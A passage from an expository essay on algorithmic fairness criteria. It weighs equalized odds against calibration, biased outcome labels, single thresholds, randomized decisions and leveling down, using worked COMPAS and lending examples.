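This requires a larger sample. Estimating the share of a group that makes up half the population takes about 2.8 times as many people as it would with honest answers.

If a trusted body already holds the group data, the adjustment needs even less disclosure. That body can calculate the eight totals and add random noise before passing them on. For ε = 1, the standard method changes each total by about two people on average. This hardly matters when each group has thousands of people, but it could distort the totals for a very small minority. The training constraint needs more than totals. A bank and the trusted body can still train a model together by using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique for calculating a joint result without revealing either side's data, but this takes much more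 computing.

These techniques protect only the data used to build a classifier. If each group has its own threshold and new applicants declare their own group, a blue applicant with a score of 2 can get a loan by claiming to be green. If randomized response protects their answers, some applicants face the wrong threshold and part of the gap returns.

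## What equal error rates leave out

The choice between adjusting a finished classifier and constraining its training matters only if equal error rates are worth having. Critics have raised several objections to this criterion, and most apply to both methods.

### The conflict with calibration

ProPublica judged COMPAS by its error rates, and its critics judged it by calibration. A month before the two papers appeared, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that these tests conflict. They considered three conditions on a risk score:

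- **Calibration within groups:** of the members of a group with a score of 0.6, 60 percent are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Approximate fairness is not much easier to achieve, because a score can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers scores from any source, including a judge's own estimates.

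Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed the same conflict for yes-or-no labels. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its positive labels that are correct. In a group of N people, the classifier finds (1 − FNR) · pN of the truly positive ones. For each of these correct labels there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − p)N truly negative people gives

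FPR = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the FPRs must differ too. With a PPV of 0.6, an FNR of 0.4 and the base rates in Zafar and colleagues' COMPAS sample, they are

Black defendants: (0.52/0.48) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 ≈ 0.43

white defendants: (0.39/0.61) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 ≈ 0.26

If a tool's high-risk labels are equally reliable for both races and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, it therefore wrongly flags 43 percent of the Black defendants who would not reoffend, but 26 percent of the white ones.

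Chouldechova compared the options. If COMPAS kept its PPVs equal and lowered the Black FPR to the white level, the Black FNR would rise from 28 to about 70 percent. Allowing the PPVs to differ is much less drastic, and she thinks it may be the best option in some cases. The hypothetical court tool from earlier, which satisfies equalized odds, has PPVs of 68 percent for Black and 56 percent for white defendants. But when PPVs differ, the same label implies a different chance of reoffending for each group, so a judge who knows this has a reason to take race into account when reading it.

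Pleiss and colleagues proved that a calibrated score can satisfy only one equal-error condition. In their generalized error rates, a truly negative person with a score of s counts as s of an error and a truly positive one as 1 − s. If the score is calibrated, a share 1 − s of the people with that score are negative and a share s are positive, so both kinds of error add up to s(1 − s) per person. The totals are therefore equal within each group, which means that

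generalized FNR = ((1 − p)/p) × generalized FPR

If a classifier's scores are calibrated in two groups with base rates of 52 and 39 percent, a generalized false positive rate of 0.30 in both groups forces the generalized false negative rates to be 0.28 and 0.47, respectively. Both error rates can be equal across the groups only if the predictions are perfect.

Defenders of equal error rates can answer that calibration is a weak guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, oppose equal error rates but give an example that supports this answer. In it, a bank scores applicants by zip code alone. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, so the score is calibrated, but Black applicants mostly live in zip codes with high default rates. The bank can refuse nearly all of them, including those whose income and credit history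 would have qualified them for a loan.

Separate thresholds for each group can equalize the error rates of the decisions without affecting the score's calibration, because they leave the score unchanged. A training constraint changes the score, and Pleiss and colleagues note that logistic regression can lose its calibration as a result. A court that also wanted reliable probabilities would then have to recalibrate the scores or fit a second model.

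### Changing the stakes

These theorems take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, studied what happens when people respond to the way an institution classifies them. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, at a personal cost c. A favorable decision is worth r, which they call the stakes. People who comply get that decision with a probability equal to the TPR, and people who don't get it with a probability equal to the FPR. A person therefore complies if

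c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The institution first equalizes the error rates by randomizing some decisions, as Hardt and colleagues do. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each complies. This makes the base rates equal, which removes the conflict.

Suppose the TPR exceeds the FPR by 0.4, and costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. If the stakes are 2.5 for everyone, people with costs below 1 comply, which is 84 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. To raise compliance in the second group to 84 percent, the institution has to double that group's stakes to 5, which makes the same decision worth twice as much to its members as to members of the first group.

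Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution. With other cost distributions, equal stakes are possible, but sometimes only by penalizing compliance. In one of their examples, the penalty reduces compliance from 50 percent in one group and 84 percent in the other to 16 percent in both.

The argument doesn't help with medical diagnoses or past crimes, which people can't change in response to a classifier. Where it does apply, following it often means replacing unequal errors with unequal fines or benefits. If the groups are races, those differences are at least as hard to defend as separate thresholds.

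### Identical statistics, different causes

Hardt and colleagues raised an objection to their own criterion by describing two situations that look the same in the data but seem very different morally. In both, two groups, coded 1 and −1, are equally large, and 88 percent of the first and 12 percent of the second repay their loans.

In the first situation, the lender knows each applicant's financial record and something that reveals the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. The record is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score is the record plus or minus one point, depending on the applicant's group.

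In the second situation, the lender knows only each applicant's income. Income differs between the groups and fully determines the chance of repaying, so the most accurate score is income.

With the right numbers, the group, the outcome and the most accurate score have exactly the same joint distribution in both situations. Here are two possible applicants:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
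|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | −1 |
| Most accurate score | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of repaying | 73% | 27% |
| Score that satisfies equalized odds | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A lender with a cutoff of 0 approves the first applicant and refuses the second. In the first situation, the second applicant has the better record (0.5 against −0.5) and loses the loan because of group membership. In the second situation, the first applicant just has a higher income. Enforcing equalized odds reverses both decisions. This removes profiling in the first situation, but in the second it denies a loan to the applicant who earns more and is more likely to repay.

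No test based only on groups, outcomes and scores can tell the two situations apart. Calibration can't, since the most accurate score is calibrated in both, and neither can any of the five conditions that Zafar and colleagues list. Even data on all the features would not be enough unless someone also knew what the features meant and what caused what.

Hardt and colleagues concluded that their criterion is a way to discover and measure possible problems, and that meeting or violating it does not prove a classifier fair or unfair. This works for an investigator, who can look into the cause of a gap in error rates before acting. It works less well for a developer who applies either paper's method, because both methods close the gap regardless of its cause. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) make a similar point in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, using the saying that a measure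 stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Both methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Hardt and colleagues advise choosing a reliable outcome and warn that its measurement may be biased. Arrest records are a poor choice by this standard. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015.

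Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom reoffend. Police arrest 320 of the reoffenders in group 0 but only 200 in group 1. One classifier predicts perfectly who reoffends, and another predicts perfectly who is arrested.

| | Predicts crimes perfectly: group 0, group 1 | Predicts arrests perfectly: group 0, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR measured by arrests | 12%, 25% | 0%, 0% |
| FNR measured by arrests | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
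| FPR measured by crimes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| FNR measured by crimes | 0%, 0% | 20%, 50% |

The first classifier makes no mistakes but fails the test, and adjusting it would introduce real errors. The second passes, although it misses half the reoffenders in the lightly policed group and only a fifth in the other. Equalized odds always permits a classifier that matches the labels perfectly, so when the labels are biased, it permits one that reproduces the bias exactly. A training constraint has the same problem, as does a calibration test based on arrests.

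Weerts and colleagues argue that error rates can't serve as a condition of fairness when measurement is biased. Their examples include clerks who are more lenient about men's late loan payments than about women's, which makes women look like worse borrowers.

Developers can sometimes choose a better outcome to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention predicting only arrests for violent offenses, where enforcement seems to be less biased, but they see no easy solution. If developers know the size of the bias, they can correct for it by adjusting a threshold. For example, if supervisors mark all the women in a company down by about the same amount, the employer can lower the women's threshold by that amount. But the recorded outcomes alone can't show how large the bias is. If its size is unknown, calculations like those of Fogliato and colleagues can show how far the true error rates might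 be from the measured ones.

### Unequal error rates under one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equal error rates even when the data are perfect. They favor estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone, which usually produces different error rates. Suppose a court knows everyone's exact risk of reoffending and detains people whose risk is at least 25 percent:

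| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk | 50 | 80 |
| People with a 40% risk | 50 | 20 |
| People who would not reoffend | 75 | 84 |
| Of these, detained | 30 | 12 |
| FPR | 40% | 14% |
| FNR | 20% | 50% |

People with the same risk get the same decision, yet the error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. On this view, discrimination is about whether the same standard applies to people at the margin (near the threshold), but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below the threshold.

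In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21 percent of Black and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offenses. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that a threshold of 25 percent is right for everyone, which means society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalize the false positive rates is then a threshold of 31 percent for Black and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these numbers the other way round, but its argument only works in this order.) White defendants with a risk between 17 and 25 percent would go to jail unnecessarily. Black defendants with a risk between 25 and 31 percent would go free, and their victims would mostly come from their own communities. Both groups could be worse off than under a single threshold.

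The journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the argument. It concludes that formal fairness criteria typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that another policy would be better on every goal in question.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also challenge the claim that equal error rates encourage better predictions. In Broward County, the area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poorer predictions don't explain the higher FPR for Black defendants. Worse predictions could even lower it. When they replaced the scores of more and more Black defendants with their average, fewer of these defendants exceeded the threshold. The FPRs became equal when the area had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. This is a good argument against equalizing the FPR alone,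 but the degraded scores would violate equalized odds, because at equal FPRs they identify a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

Defenders can accept the statistics and still think that the errors matter. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, people in the higher-scoring group who don't reoffend have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. Chouldechova calculated what this can cost them. If a high-risk label brings the longest permitted sentence and a low-risk label the shortest, the average difference between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend is

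(longest sentence − shortest sentence) × (Black FPR − white FPR)

With sentences of zero and 12 months and COMPAS's FPRs, this is about 2.6 months. Differences in age, sex, prior offenses and current charge explain only part of the FPR gap. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for these factors.

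Another defense of equal error rates is that the difference in base rates may itself be unjust. Weerts and colleagues consider a lender whose female customers default more often because more of them are single parents with unpredictable expenses. If past injustice caused the difference, the lender might reasonably regard wrongly refusing a woman as worse than wrongly refusing a man, and use a more lenient threshold for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow different thresholds when a decision affects the groups differently or has wider social benefits. But thresholds justified in this way won't necessarily equalize error rates.

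A single threshold is also unfair if the scores are unfair. The bank that scored people by zip code applied one threshold to everyone, but comparing error rates would have shown that it rejected creditworthy Black applicants far more often than creditworthy white ones.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a gap in error rates as evidence of discrimination. It is a weaker reason to reject equal error rates as a deliberate choice about who should bear the burden of uncertain predictions, because that choice depends on values. The objection applies equally to training constraints, which try to equalize error rates by moving the model's scores away from its best estimates of risk.

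### Decisions by chance

To satisfy equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues' adjustment often has to make some decisions at random, so two people in the same group with the same score can get different results. Weerts and colleagues point out that people expect reasons for important decisions, and that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the result of a coin toss.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) show in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that applicants' chances of a loan may not match their risk of default. They applied the version of equalised odds with two thresholds per group to credit scores, which were not on the usual scale. White applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both had a 50 percent chance of a loan, although the second was 6.6 times as likely to default. At a score of 24.5 the chance was zero, although the risk of default was only 1.03 times as high as at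 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2 percent chance, but no white applicant between the two thresholds did.

A defense of the method is that it randomizes only between the thresholds, where the score is supposed to be least certain. Weerts and colleagues reply that a badly calibrated score may not reflect real uncertainty, and that nothing limits the distance between the thresholds, so in an extreme case everyone in a group could receive a random decision.

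Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with a curve that rises smoothly with the score. In tests on credit and COMPAS data, this preserved equalized odds and accuracy while giving similar people similar chances. But decisions for scores between the thresholds are still random. Requiring only equal opportunity, or allowing a small gap in error rates between groups as Cruz and Hardt do, can remove most or all of the randomness.

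A training constraint avoids the problem, since the finished classifier always gives the same decision to people with the same features. The prediction for a borderline person may still depend on chance, though, through which cases happened to be in the training data.

### Leveling down

In the earlier worked example, enforcing equalized odds doubled the number of mistakes in one group and did not benefit the other. Philosophers have long objected to equality that makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

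This objection also applies to training constraints. Exact equalized odds puts both groups at the same point in the ROC plot, and no method can predict the worse-predicted group better than the available data allow. If that group's best achievable curve is below the other's, the other group's predictions have to get worse. But training can look for a different use of the features that predicts the worse-predicted group better, while separate thresholds can't improve a group's ROC curve.

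Whether leveling down helps anyone depends on what the decision distributes. Weerts and colleagues compare job interviews with medical treatment. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, wrongly rejecting a candidate from one group opens a place for someone from the other group, which may be defensible if that group has suffered past injustice. But diagnosing a disease less accurately in one group doesn't help patients in the other.

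The most direct remedy is to improve the predictions for the group with more errors. Pleiss and colleagues recommend doing this for recidivism scores by collecting more data or finding more informative features. A regulator could also set a maximum error rate for every group, as in Elzayn and Fish's model. Under equal opportunity, raising the lower TPR avoids leveling down, but more people in that group then get loans they can't repay. A default harms the borrower as well as the lender.
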